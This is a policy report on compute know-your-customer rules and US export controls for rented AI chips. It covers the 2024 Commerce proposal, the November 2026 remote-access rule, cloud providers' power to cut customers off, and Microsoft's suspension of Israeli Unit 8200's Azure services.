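| Verify | Every customer | The same large customers, including ID numbers | Foreign customers and foreign owners only; no ID numbers |
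| Find the owners | 25% stake or substantial control | Same test | Same test |
| Rate the risk | Bank decides, with closer checks on risky customers | Government defines high-risk profiles | Provider decides |
| Keep watching | Payments | Chip-hours and changes in use | Changes of ownership, accuracy of records, large training runs |
| Report | Suspicious activity | High-risk customers | Large foreign training runs, suspicious or not |

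### Costs, objections and an unfinished rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the bureau did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low estimate assumes 25 providers, and the high one adds 1,812 telecommunications resellers, though the bureau conceded that most of them probably don't resell cloud services.

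The estimate of about $39 for a single identity check, based on 20 minutes of a manager's time, is more useful. The bureau assumed that each firm would do 100 to 1,000 checks a year, which looks far too low for the four providers that dominate the market. At the same rate, a provider that opened a million foreign accounts a year would pay $39 million, although it would presumably automate most of the work. Egan and Heim's scheme would avoid this expense because hardly any of those accounts would come near their threshold.

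The Department had already received 21 comments on an earlier notice in 2021. Companies said that providers had no standard set of customer data and normally asked only for an email address and a payment method. Most respondents expected the new duties to be burdensome. In response, the Department let each provider design a programme to suit its size and risks, and dropped the idea of checking national ID numbers. Some commenters feared that the threat of bans would drive foreign customers to foreign clouds, and under the draft rule the Secretary must weigh competitive harm before imposing a ban. Others thought that capable hackers would get around the identity checks, an objection the Department recorded but did not answer directly.

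ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, raised the same doubt in the 2024 round. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds, but argued that flaws in the proposal would make it ineffective. Allison and Triolo raised a more practical problem with the training reports. A provider can see how much computing a customer uses, but it would probably have to rely on what the customer says about its own security practices and past breaches.

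Agencies normally answer such comments when they issue a final rule. Allison and Triolo expected one by the end of 2024, but AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, described the rule as not yet enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In April 2026, Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, still listed the rule at the stage it reached when comments closed in April 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the proposal's training reports and foreign-reseller duties. Trump's own 2021 order covers only the identity checks and the power to ban accounts.

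### Rules elsewhere

India has gone further on identity. In April 2022 its national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, directed data centres and cloud providers to record each customer's validated name, address and contact details, ownership pattern and purpose in hiring the service. Providers must keep the records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The directions are part of general cybersecurity policy and contain no compute threshold or duty to report training runs.

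The European Union's AI Act places the reporting duty on the developer. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission, whether it rents or owns its chips. The rule therefore covers developers that have no outside provider, but it relies on developers to report themselves, and no cloud company has to confirm what they declare.

Allison and Triolo suggest combining the two approaches. Developers would report to their own governments, governments would share selected information, and American cloud companies would only confirm that a customer had filed its report. Allies might accept this more readily than a system that sends details of their companies' training runs directly to the US government.

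### A customer asks for 5,000 chips

A hypothetical company, Larkfield AI, was formed in Delaware six weeks ago and is wholly owned by a holding company in Singapore. It asks an American cloud provider for 5,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days to train a customer-service model. That is 10.8 million chip-hours, worth $27 million at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour.

The provider first collects Larkfield's name, address and payment details. This would catch a customer who is already on a sanctions list or whose details are inconsistent, but Larkfield is six weeks old, so it is on no list. The provider then verifies that Delaware registered the company and that the bank account belongs to it. This check would catch a forged certificate but not a properly registered front company, because all its documents are genuine.

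Finding the owners is harder. Larkfield is legally a US person because it was formed in Delaware, and under the Commerce proposal the provider could stop checking if all its beneficial owners were American too. The provider therefore has to identify the people behind the Singapore company. If one Singaporean investor holds 60%, the provider must verify that investor. If five investors hold 20% each, none reaches the 25% threshold, and they could count as beneficial owners only under the vaguer test of "substantial control". Larkfield might name its American chief executive as the one person in control and avoid the remaining checks.

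The provider would get little help from federal records. Egan and Heim had hoped that a new FinCEN rule, due to start in January 2024, would make companies disclose their owners, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States.

Larkfield would probably run into trouble at the risk rating. It has no history and presumably no revenue, yet it is about to spend $27 million. Egan and Heim's profile lists unclear funding as a warning sign, and the provider could refuse to go ahead until Larkfield explained where the money came from. But many honest AI start-ups also have foreign investors, no revenue and very large computing bills, so the provider would stop some of them as well.

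Once the machines are running, the provider can check whether Larkfield is training a model and connecting from the places it named. It would also notice if Larkfield asked for 15,000 more chips. But the provider cannot tell from chip-hours or network traffic whether the model is learning to answer complaints or to write malicious software.

Whether anyone reports Larkfield to the government depends on the compute threshold. Over 90 days, 5,000 H100s could perform at most 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in the 16-bit format, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, the Commerce proposal would require no training report for either total. Larkfield could pass 10²⁶ if it later extended the contract to a year, and the proposal covers deals that become reportable after a change of plan. The provider would still have to decide whether a Delaware company was training the model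 on behalf of its foreign parent.

Egan and Heim's threshold is lower, and whether Larkfield crosses it depends on the chip utilisation the provider assumes. At 40% utilisation, Larkfield would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is roughly three quarters of the threshold, which is the estimate for GPT-4, and would trigger the first warning but not the second. If the provider assumed peak speed, Larkfield would be at nearly twice the threshold and would need full checks before it started.

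### What a chip seller would learn

If Larkfield bought the chips instead of renting them, the seller could ask for the same company papers and list of owners. The seller would also learn where to deliver the chips, which might be the most revealing information. Five thousand H100s with their servers draw more than 6 megawatts, so a real buyer needs a suitable building or a contract with someone who has one. A six-week-old company with neither should worry any seller. A cloud provider would have no reason to ask about a building, because its customers don't need one.

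The seller might have no dealings with Larkfield. Chipmakers supply many of their chips through server manufacturers and distributors, and each intermediary may know only the next buyer. The seller also does not normally need to know what the buyer's own customers will do, but the November 2026 rule on remote access now requires exporters to consider this for some chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers chips bound for some data centres that serve Chinese-owned companies.

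Under the Commerce proposal, Larkfield would have to tell its cloud provider about new beneficial owners, though a company that wanted to hide them might not report them. A chip seller, by contrast, would not hear about a new shareholder after delivery unless Larkfield came back for repairs or more chips.

### How far the banking comparison holds

Egan and Heim describe American banks as largely ignoring their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reports rose sharply across the industry after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Because banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers began splitting large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring, which Congress eventually made a crime. A published compute threshold would give cloud customers a similar incentive to split large workloads into smaller ones.

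The checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Spending and the number of reports measure effort, not how much money laundering the checks prevent, which Egan and Heim do not estimate. The banking record is good evidence that a government can make an industry collect the information, but much weaker evidence that the information stops determined criminals.

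A compute scheme limited to the largest customers would be easier to run than a bank's in one respect, because few customers rent thousands of accelerators at a time. A big bank must search millions of account holders' payments by computer for odd patterns, whereas each large compute contract is worth enough to pay for a proper investigation. Egan and Heim suggest that government staff could spot-check companies individually. The Commerce proposal would lose this advantage because it would cover every foreign customer, even those renting only a small server.

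Cloud providers would find it harder than banks to decide what counts as suspicious. Banks look for the proceeds of crime, and they have learned from decades of prosecutions what laundering looks like. Training a large model is normally legal, and providers have no comparable record of harmful training runs. A provider can check a customer's name against the Entity List, but no government lists developers likely to build something dangerous by accident. KYC is therefore much better suited to keeping chips away from known adversaries than to judging the safety of an unknown start-up's model.

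Banks also work within an international system. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes common standards and names countries that fail to apply them, and 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information through the Egmont Group. Egan and Heim would like a similar organisation for AI computing. Without one, a customer that fails an American provider's checks can look for a provider in a country that doesn't require them. They propose first persuading other governments to require checks, then withholding American chips from those that refuse.

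## What does US export law require when chips are rented rather than shipped?

Until November 2026, US export law mostly controlled where an AI chip went and who received it, and did little to control who used it over a network. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips could rent the same chips from a data centre in Malaysia or Japan. Now anyone who supplies advanced chips to an overseas data centre needs a US licence if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is the computing power of about 760 Nvidia H100s.

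### Why renting did not count as exporting

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces, apply to goods, software and technology. Exporting an item means sending it out of the United States, and reexporting it means sending it from one foreign country to another. When a customer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Singapore, the chip stays in Singapore and the customer receives only the results of a calculation.

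In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau took a similar view of software, holding that a foreigner could use a program on an American server as long as they could not download it or obtain the code.

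These opinions became much more important after October 2022, when the bureau began restricting sales of advanced chips to China. In November 2023 it extended the restrictions to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Sellers then needed a licence to supply the chips, anywhere in the world, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the regulations' list of arms-embargoed countries. The list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

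A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would need a licence to buy the chips, but a Malaysian-owned data centre could buy them and rent them all to that subsidiary.

In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied. It had received questions about this, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The bureau added that "bona fide" data-centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations did not have to stop their ongoing activities.

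### Two earlier attempts to close the gap

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. The bureau would have judged each application by the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient accepted.

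It also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, meaning those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A foreign customer could still rent American chips to train such a model, but needed a licence to send the weights abroad.

The weights control affected cloud providers too, because a provider could be liable for helping a customer export a model illegally. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised providers facing this risk to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and to apply for a licence if necessary. The control left the 2009 opinion intact because the control applied to the model that came out of the data centre, not to the rental. It also would not have covered any model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

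Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion rule. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Kharon, a risk-research firm, quotes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. AI infrastructure companies had also lobbied against it. Some of them had data-centre projects in Malaysia, Brazil or India, where the rule would have limited how much computing power they could install, according to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*.

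The bureau only partly returned to the 2009 position. It warned that a provider might need a licence to train AI models for Chinese-headquartered companies if it knew the work was linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but a provider with an ordinary commercial customer faced little risk.

Congress has also tried to control rentals more directly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access by foreigners to that list, so the Department could require a licence for the rental itself, even if the chip never left the United States. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026. In mid-November, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) mentioned a bill still pending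 in the Senate, probably this one. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### How the November 2026 rule works

The administration acted without waiting for the Senate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applied before the public could comment. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and adds a new section, 15 CFR 744.24, to the export regulations.

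The new section is an end-use control, so whether a licence is needed depends on how the chip will be used as well as where it is going. It covers advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology.

Suppose a Japanese data-centre operator orders 2,000 H100s from a server maker in Taiwan, having agreed to rent 1,000 of them to a robotics company in Osaka whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The server maker needs a US licence if it has "knowledge" of the planned rental when it ships the servers. Knowledge has the same broad meaning as in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on identity checks, so the server maker takes a risk if it never asks about the operator's customers. It has a much better defence if it asks sensible questions and the operator lies convincingly.

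The customer in Osaka counts because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even though the customer is a Japanese company and the chips will stay in Japan. The test is where a data centre's customers are headquartered, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the covered data centres as being in embargoed countries. Checking only where a company is registered would miss some companies the test covers, such as ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, which is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but headquartered in Beijing.

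A customer's headquarters can be easier to establish than its beneficial ownership, but operators have to check both. The bureau expects data centres and exporters to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. A 30% Chinese shareholder might not make the customer's ultimate parent Chinese, but an operator that missed the shareholder would have trouble showing that it had investigated properly.

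The licence requirement applies only if the data centre provides these customers with "significant" computing power, which the rule defines as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A thousand H100s come to about 15.8 million, so the server maker needs a licence. If the operator had agreed to rent out only 700, the total would be about 11.1 million and this section would not require a licence.

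Splitting the chips between two buildings may not keep the operator under the limit. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centres", sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. If our operator put 500 of the customer's chips in Osaka and 500 in Sapporo, each site would be below the limit, but linking them this way would put the operator over it. Cloud companies often link their sites this way. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to covered customers from everything else.

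How the limit applies to several small customers is less clear. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering computing power for "companies" in the listed countries, while Wiley refers to "an entity" there. Ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the limit if the operator had to add them together, but not if it could count each separately. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how computing power is added up.

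Suppose the operator had no Chinese customers when the servers arrived, and signed the Osaka company six months later. The server maker did nothing wrong, because it had no knowledge of a prohibited use at the time. But under the export regulations, a change in an item's end use counts as an in-country transfer, even if the item doesn't move. The operator would need a licence before going over the limit. Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale.

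Using a mostly foreign server does not exempt the operator either. Under the *de minimis* rule, export law normally ignores a small share of controlled American content in a foreign-made product. The new section removes that allowance when somebody in the supply chain knows about the prohibited use.

### How many chips fit under the limit

TPP is a measure of a chip's peak speed, adjusted for the length of the numbers it works with:

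**TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations a second × bits in each number**

Regulators use whichever number format gives the highest result. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its result is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the result is the same. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 chips.

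The table gives the equivalent for other accelerators, based on the makers' published speeds.

| Accelerator | Approximate TPP | Chips that fit under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 15,800 | 760 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 330 |
| Google Ironwood TPU (2025) | 36,900 | 325 |

A full Ironwood pod, with 9,216 chips, would be about 28 times over the limit.

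A Chinese developer with 760 H100s could not train a 2026 frontier model in a useful time. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in the 16-bit format. They would take a little over two years to match the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

But some important models need far less computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s but slower connections. A developer with 760 H100s could do the same work in about five months. V3 was among the best openly available models when it came out, so a developer that uses its chips efficiently could do a fairly serious training run within the limit.

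The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small shipments offers a rough comparison. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, puts it at 26,900,000 TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. The exemption applied to chips sold rather than rented, and buyers headquartered in China could not use it in China. Still, the new limit is less than half as high and does not reset each year.

TPP also measures the computing power a customer has at one time rather than the total computation it performs. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for a week uses about 1.7 million chip-hours and is far over the limit, while one that keeps 750 of them for three years uses almost 20 million and stays under it. The rule is therefore a poor measure of the largest model a customer could train. It is simple to apply, though, because an operator can count each customer's chips without estimating utilisation or recognising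 a training run.

### Existing customers and exceptions

Many data centres were already renting chips to Chinese companies when the rule came out. Morrison Foerster reports that section 744.24(b)(3) gives data centres above the limit 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

The threat probably reflects a weakness in the rule's legal basis. If a chip arrived in 2025 and has served the same Chinese customer ever since, nobody is exporting it now or changing its use, so it is hard to identify a new transaction that requires a licence. But the bureau can refuse to let the operator buy more chips, which may be enough to make a company comply if it needs the newest hardware to compete.

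Morrison Foerster also says that the rule contains "significant but contestable" claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions will have good reason to contest those claims.

The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers these less of a threat to national security. The exception is sensible in principle, since a shopping site's suggestions have little military value, but compliance will be difficult to check. Recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips, and a provider usually cannot tell from usage metadata what a model is for. ByteDance needs computing power for both. An operator that rented it 5,000 chips for TikTok's recommendations would have to rely largely on ByteDance's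 account of what it was running, unless ByteDance agreed to closer monitoring.

### A condition attached to the hardware

Renting out computing power is still not an export, but a supplier now needs this licence to send a chip abroad if the data centre will use it to provide large amounts of computing power to certain customers. Wiley concludes that the new rule narrows the bureau's earlier position without completely overturning it.

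This lets the United States regulate companies that have no other connection with it. Taiwan's TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, but it uses American technology and equipment. The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to certain foreign-made items produced with such technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule keeps this provision's worldwide scope for advanced chips. The operator in our example is Japanese, its supplier is Taiwanese and its customer is registered in Osaka, but all depend on a chip that American law controls.

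The condition also creates a duty to know the customer. The seller has to ask the data centre whom it will serve, and the data centre has to investigate its customers to answer. Unlike the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, the requirement mainly concerns where the customer and its owners are based. An operator that rents small numbers of chips to thousands of businesses can concentrate on the few whose orders could bring it near the limit.

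The two measures cover almost opposite groups of companies. The 2024 proposal would have applied to American providers but not to their foreign subsidiaries, while the new rule applies to overseas data centres regardless of who owns them. Egan and Heim's scheme concentrated on large customers, but the new rule sets a much lower limit and covers every company headquartered in the listed countries, whether or not the government suspects it of wrongdoing.

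US export law treats cloud-only chips like any others. When Google ships TPUs to its own data centre in Singapore, it is exporting them, even though it has not sold them. It would need a licence if it knew that the data centre would provide more than about 325 Ironwood chips to a Chinese company. A cloud-only supplier can comply more easily, though, because it can look up its own customers. Nvidia has to ask the company that bought its chips who is using them, and judge whether the answer is true.

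### Which rentals need no licence

Under the new section, companies headquartered outside the listed countries can rent any number of chips. A German carmaker or a Saudi AI company could rent 100,000 without anyone having to ask the US government about the model being trained. The control targets China and a few other adversaries and is not designed to find dangerous AI projects in general.

Smaller rentals also remain unrestricted. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from one operator, and the rule on linked data centres would not stop it from renting another 700 from an unrelated operator elsewhere. It would struggle to train one large model across both sets, but it could use them for separate projects.

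A larger omission is rental inside the United States. The bureau describes the control as applying to "overseas data centers", and installing a chip in Virginia is not an export, so a Chinese company that rented 5,000 chips there would appear to fall outside the new section. The unfinished 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify this customer. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights might have stopped the customer from sending a very large model's weights to China, but the November rule has just repealed that control. The warning about military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction would still matter, as would the Entity List, but a commercial developer might have no link to either.

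One practical reason to worry less about data centres in Virginia is that American authorities can investigate them, serve their owners with court orders and see who is paying. They have much less power over an operator in Johor. But if Congress thinks Chinese companies should not have this much American computing power at all, it would need something like the Remote Access Security Act to cover chips in the United States.

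The rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only this geographical requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence under section 744.24 to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

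Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Egan and Heim proposed similar pressure, but their aim was to spread a common standard rather than enforce an American rule.

### The arguments over the rule

The case for the rule is straightforward. A chip performs the same calculations for a tenant as for an owner, and a ban on buying it achieves little if the buyer can rent it next door. In its press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said that it wanted restrictions on remote access to match those on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

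US export law is less strict about renting chips than about selling them. Since 2023, selling advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company has required a licence, with no allowance for the first 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), but a data centre can still rent such a company several hundred chips without one. The difference makes some sense, because a tenant has to keep paying and cannot resell the chips. The policy on sales has also become less strict. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security has since January 2026 reviewed applications to sell certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it should refuse them.

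Industry's immediate concern is liability. Morales reports that Nvidia warned customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. An operator that signed a three-year contract with a Chinese company when this was lawful now has to obtain a licence, reduce the service below the limit or risk losing its supply of chips. Morrison Foerster says that some of the rule's provisions came as a surprise and will have major effects on many industries.

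The way the government made the rule has also drawn criticism. The bureau's press release said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The bureau will have to interpret and enforce a technical threshold that other parts of government chose, though the rule's origin does not make it wrong.

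Johnson notes that the Commerce Department used its powers under the 2018 Act to issue the rule without the usual notice and comment. The rule came out days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned amid allegations about a customer suspected of diverting chips to China. A long consultation would have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts and operators time to stock up. It would also have given engineers a chance to point out problems with the definition of linked data centres before anyone had to comply with it.

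The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Operators with existing Chinese customers then have only 29 days left to get their licences, so most will have to apply before they know whether the bureau intends to change the threshold.

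## Can a cloud provider stop a customer who breaks the rules?

A cloud provider can cut a customer off within minutes, and its standard contract usually allows this. But it cannot take back a model the customer has already copied out of the cloud, and neither Google Cloud nor Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a general rule against training very large models. In the best-documented cut-off so far, Microsoft acted against an Israeli military unit in 2025 only after journalists had reported what the unit was doing, and the unit had reportedly moved its data by the time Microsoft acted.

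### From a refusal to a shutdown

Closing an account is one of several options. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe, with record-keeping last because it matters most when the other options have failed. The times are approximate and count from when someone at the provider decides to act.

| Step | How soon it works | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the account | Before the customer uses anything | The customer can apply elsewhere |
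| Cap the number of chips | At once, for new requests | Work the customer does under the cap |
| Ask for an explanation | Days or weeks | Computing that continues in the meantime |
| Slow or pause a job | Seconds to minutes | Copies of the model saved earlier |
| Suspend the account | Minutes | Models and data already copied out |
| Preserve records | At once, if the records still exist | The harm itself |

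Heim and colleagues also mention fines and reports to the authorities. They rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, because providers control their machines physically and through software, and already use this power widely. Blocking a particular model is not currently possible, because the provider would have to see the customer's code or data to know which model a machine was running.

In doubtful cases, a provider can reasonably ask the customer for an explanation, as banks do when a payment looks odd. An honest customer might show that it is training several small models rather than one large one. But the job usually keeps running while the provider waits. If the provider allowed a week for a reply, the customer with 20,000 H100s in the earlier example would perform about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilisation, or about 8% of its 90-day run.

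Pausing is much faster, because a large training run stops almost immediately if the provider blocks traffic between the machines. The customer loses little, since developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, and can resume from the latest one. A pause is therefore a fairly safe response to a suspicion that may be wrong.

Checkpoints also mean that a shutdown can come too late, because the customer may already have copied one out of the data centre. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under three minutes. If the customer copies out a checkpoint every day and the provider suspends the account on day 80 of a 90-day training run, the customer keeps a nearly finished model. The provider meters outgoing data, so it might know that a model-sized amount had left.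 The customer would need other chips to run the model, but far fewer than it needed for training.

Shutting off a customer's access does not affect models it has already trained and downloaded. This limits an argument that Heim and Egan made to the US government in 2023. They advised against banning whole countries from renting large amounts of computing power, partly because providers could quickly shut off access once a serious risk emerged. They expected American developers to reach each new level of capability first, which would give the government early warning. That warning could come too late if a foreign customer were close behind and had already downloaded what it trained.

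After a shutdown, investigators need the account, billing and network records that connect a job to real people. Heim and colleagues want the law to require providers to keep these records, since a developer doing something illegal may keep none of its own. Standard contracts are less useful for preserving the customer's files. AWS normally keeps a departing customer's data for 30 days, but its customer agreement doesn't guarantee this when AWS ends the contract for cause. AWS could then delete the files an investigator most wanted, unless a law or court order prevented it.

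### What the contracts forbid

Cloud companies publish acceptable-use policies, which list what customers may not do with their services. AWS's policy, which dates from July 2021, prohibits six things: illegal or fraudulent activity, violating other people's rights, encouraging violence or other serious harm, child sexual exploitation, attacks on computer systems, and spam. Google Cloud's list is longer but just as general. Neither policy mentions training AI models or limits their size.

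Google Cloud (2026) had almost the same list in February. It has since added a paragraph that applies the policy to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), but nothing about AI training.

As Microsoft describes them, its rules for the Azure cloud go further. Microsoft (2025) described an acceptable-use policy and an AI code of conduct that require human oversight and access controls, and forbid using its cloud and AI services to harm people or organisations. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* lists mass surveillance of civilians among the forbidden uses. The rules it describes concern the harm a customer does, not how much computing the customer uses.

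The general clauses could still cover some training. A customer building a model to break into computers would probably violate all three companies' rules, though a provider could act only if it found out. Google also forbids customers to circumvent any aspect of its services, which would presumably cover tampering with its monitoring software.

AWS claims the right to investigate any suspected violation, and customers agree to help fix it. But its agreement also includes the usual promise not to look at customers' content, so if AWS suspected a forbidden training run, it would have to rely mainly on usage metadata and whatever the customer chose to show.

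Suspending a customer is easier to justify than ending the contract. AWS can suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice if the customer materially breaches the agreement, or if AWS reasonably determines that the customer's activity poses a security risk, could be fraudulent or could expose AWS to liability. It can end the contract immediately if the problem can't be fixed, or to comply with "requests of governmental entities", which need not be court orders. For forbidden content, however, its service terms give the customer two business days to remove the material before AWS may act. Google's policy specifies only that a violation may lead to suspension or termination under the customer's contract.

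AWS watches customers of Bedrock, its finished-model service, more closely than customers who rent chips. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, software checks what users type and what the models produce, without human review. These checks don't cover a customer who runs its own model on rented chips, because its requests don't go through Bedrock.

### Terms for a whole cluster

The largest customers often negotiate their own contracts, and the terms are rarely public, but some terms of one deal have come out. In May 2026 SpaceX, which has absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, leased Anthropic its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had kept the right to take the cluster back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity".

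The press release did not mention such a right, and it is unclear whether the contract includes one. If it does, a court might struggle to say what would trigger it, and SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, would presumably be the first to judge whether that had happened.

The ordinary notice period may matter more. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that Musk later described a 180-day lease that could then end on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could take back the cluster this way without showing that Anthropic had harmed anyone, but 90 days is long enough to complete a large training run. AWS's standard agreement has a similar exit, with 30 days' notice.

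### How Microsoft cut off Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft Azure to store phone calls it had intercepted from Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources cited in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) said the unit had concluded that its own equipment could not hold an entire population's calls. The collection reached as much as 8,000 terabytes, in a data centre in the Netherlands, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian article republished by the Irish Examiner.

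Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its technology once. In May 2025, after employees and the public raised concerns, the company announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the military had broken Microsoft's terms. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the Guardian's more precise allegations. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees that nobody had opened the customer's files. The investigators instead studied Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including details of the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

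Records like these can show that a military customer is storing an unusual amount of data in an unusual place, but not that the data consists of phone calls. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticises the final report because the investigators never examined the data's contents.

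On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been legitimate, and Covington's findings did not change afterwards.

By then Unit 8200 had apparently moved the data. The Guardian's sources said that it left the Netherlands within days of the August article and that the unit planned to transfer it to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. Berger cites Israeli press reports in which military officials said that the unit had backed up its data before losing access and that the cut-off had not damaged its operations. The officials had a reason to play down the effect, but the unit had 50 days between the article and Microsoft's announcement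 in which to back up its data.

An AI developer would need much less time. Moving 8,000 terabytes over the 100-gigabit connection in the earlier example would take about a week, but the trillion-weight model is 4,000 times smaller.

Microsoft has since promised stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts, and has given employees a way to report misuse anonymously. None of the five follow-up steps it listed involves new technical monitoring of customers. That fits how the case came to light, since the crucial information came from people who knew what the unit was doing.

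### No known case over training

There appears to be no publicly reported case of a cloud provider cutting off a customer because of a model the customer was training. Providers may have done so quietly, since neither side would have much reason to publicise it. It would not be surprising if they never had, given how little their policies cover training.

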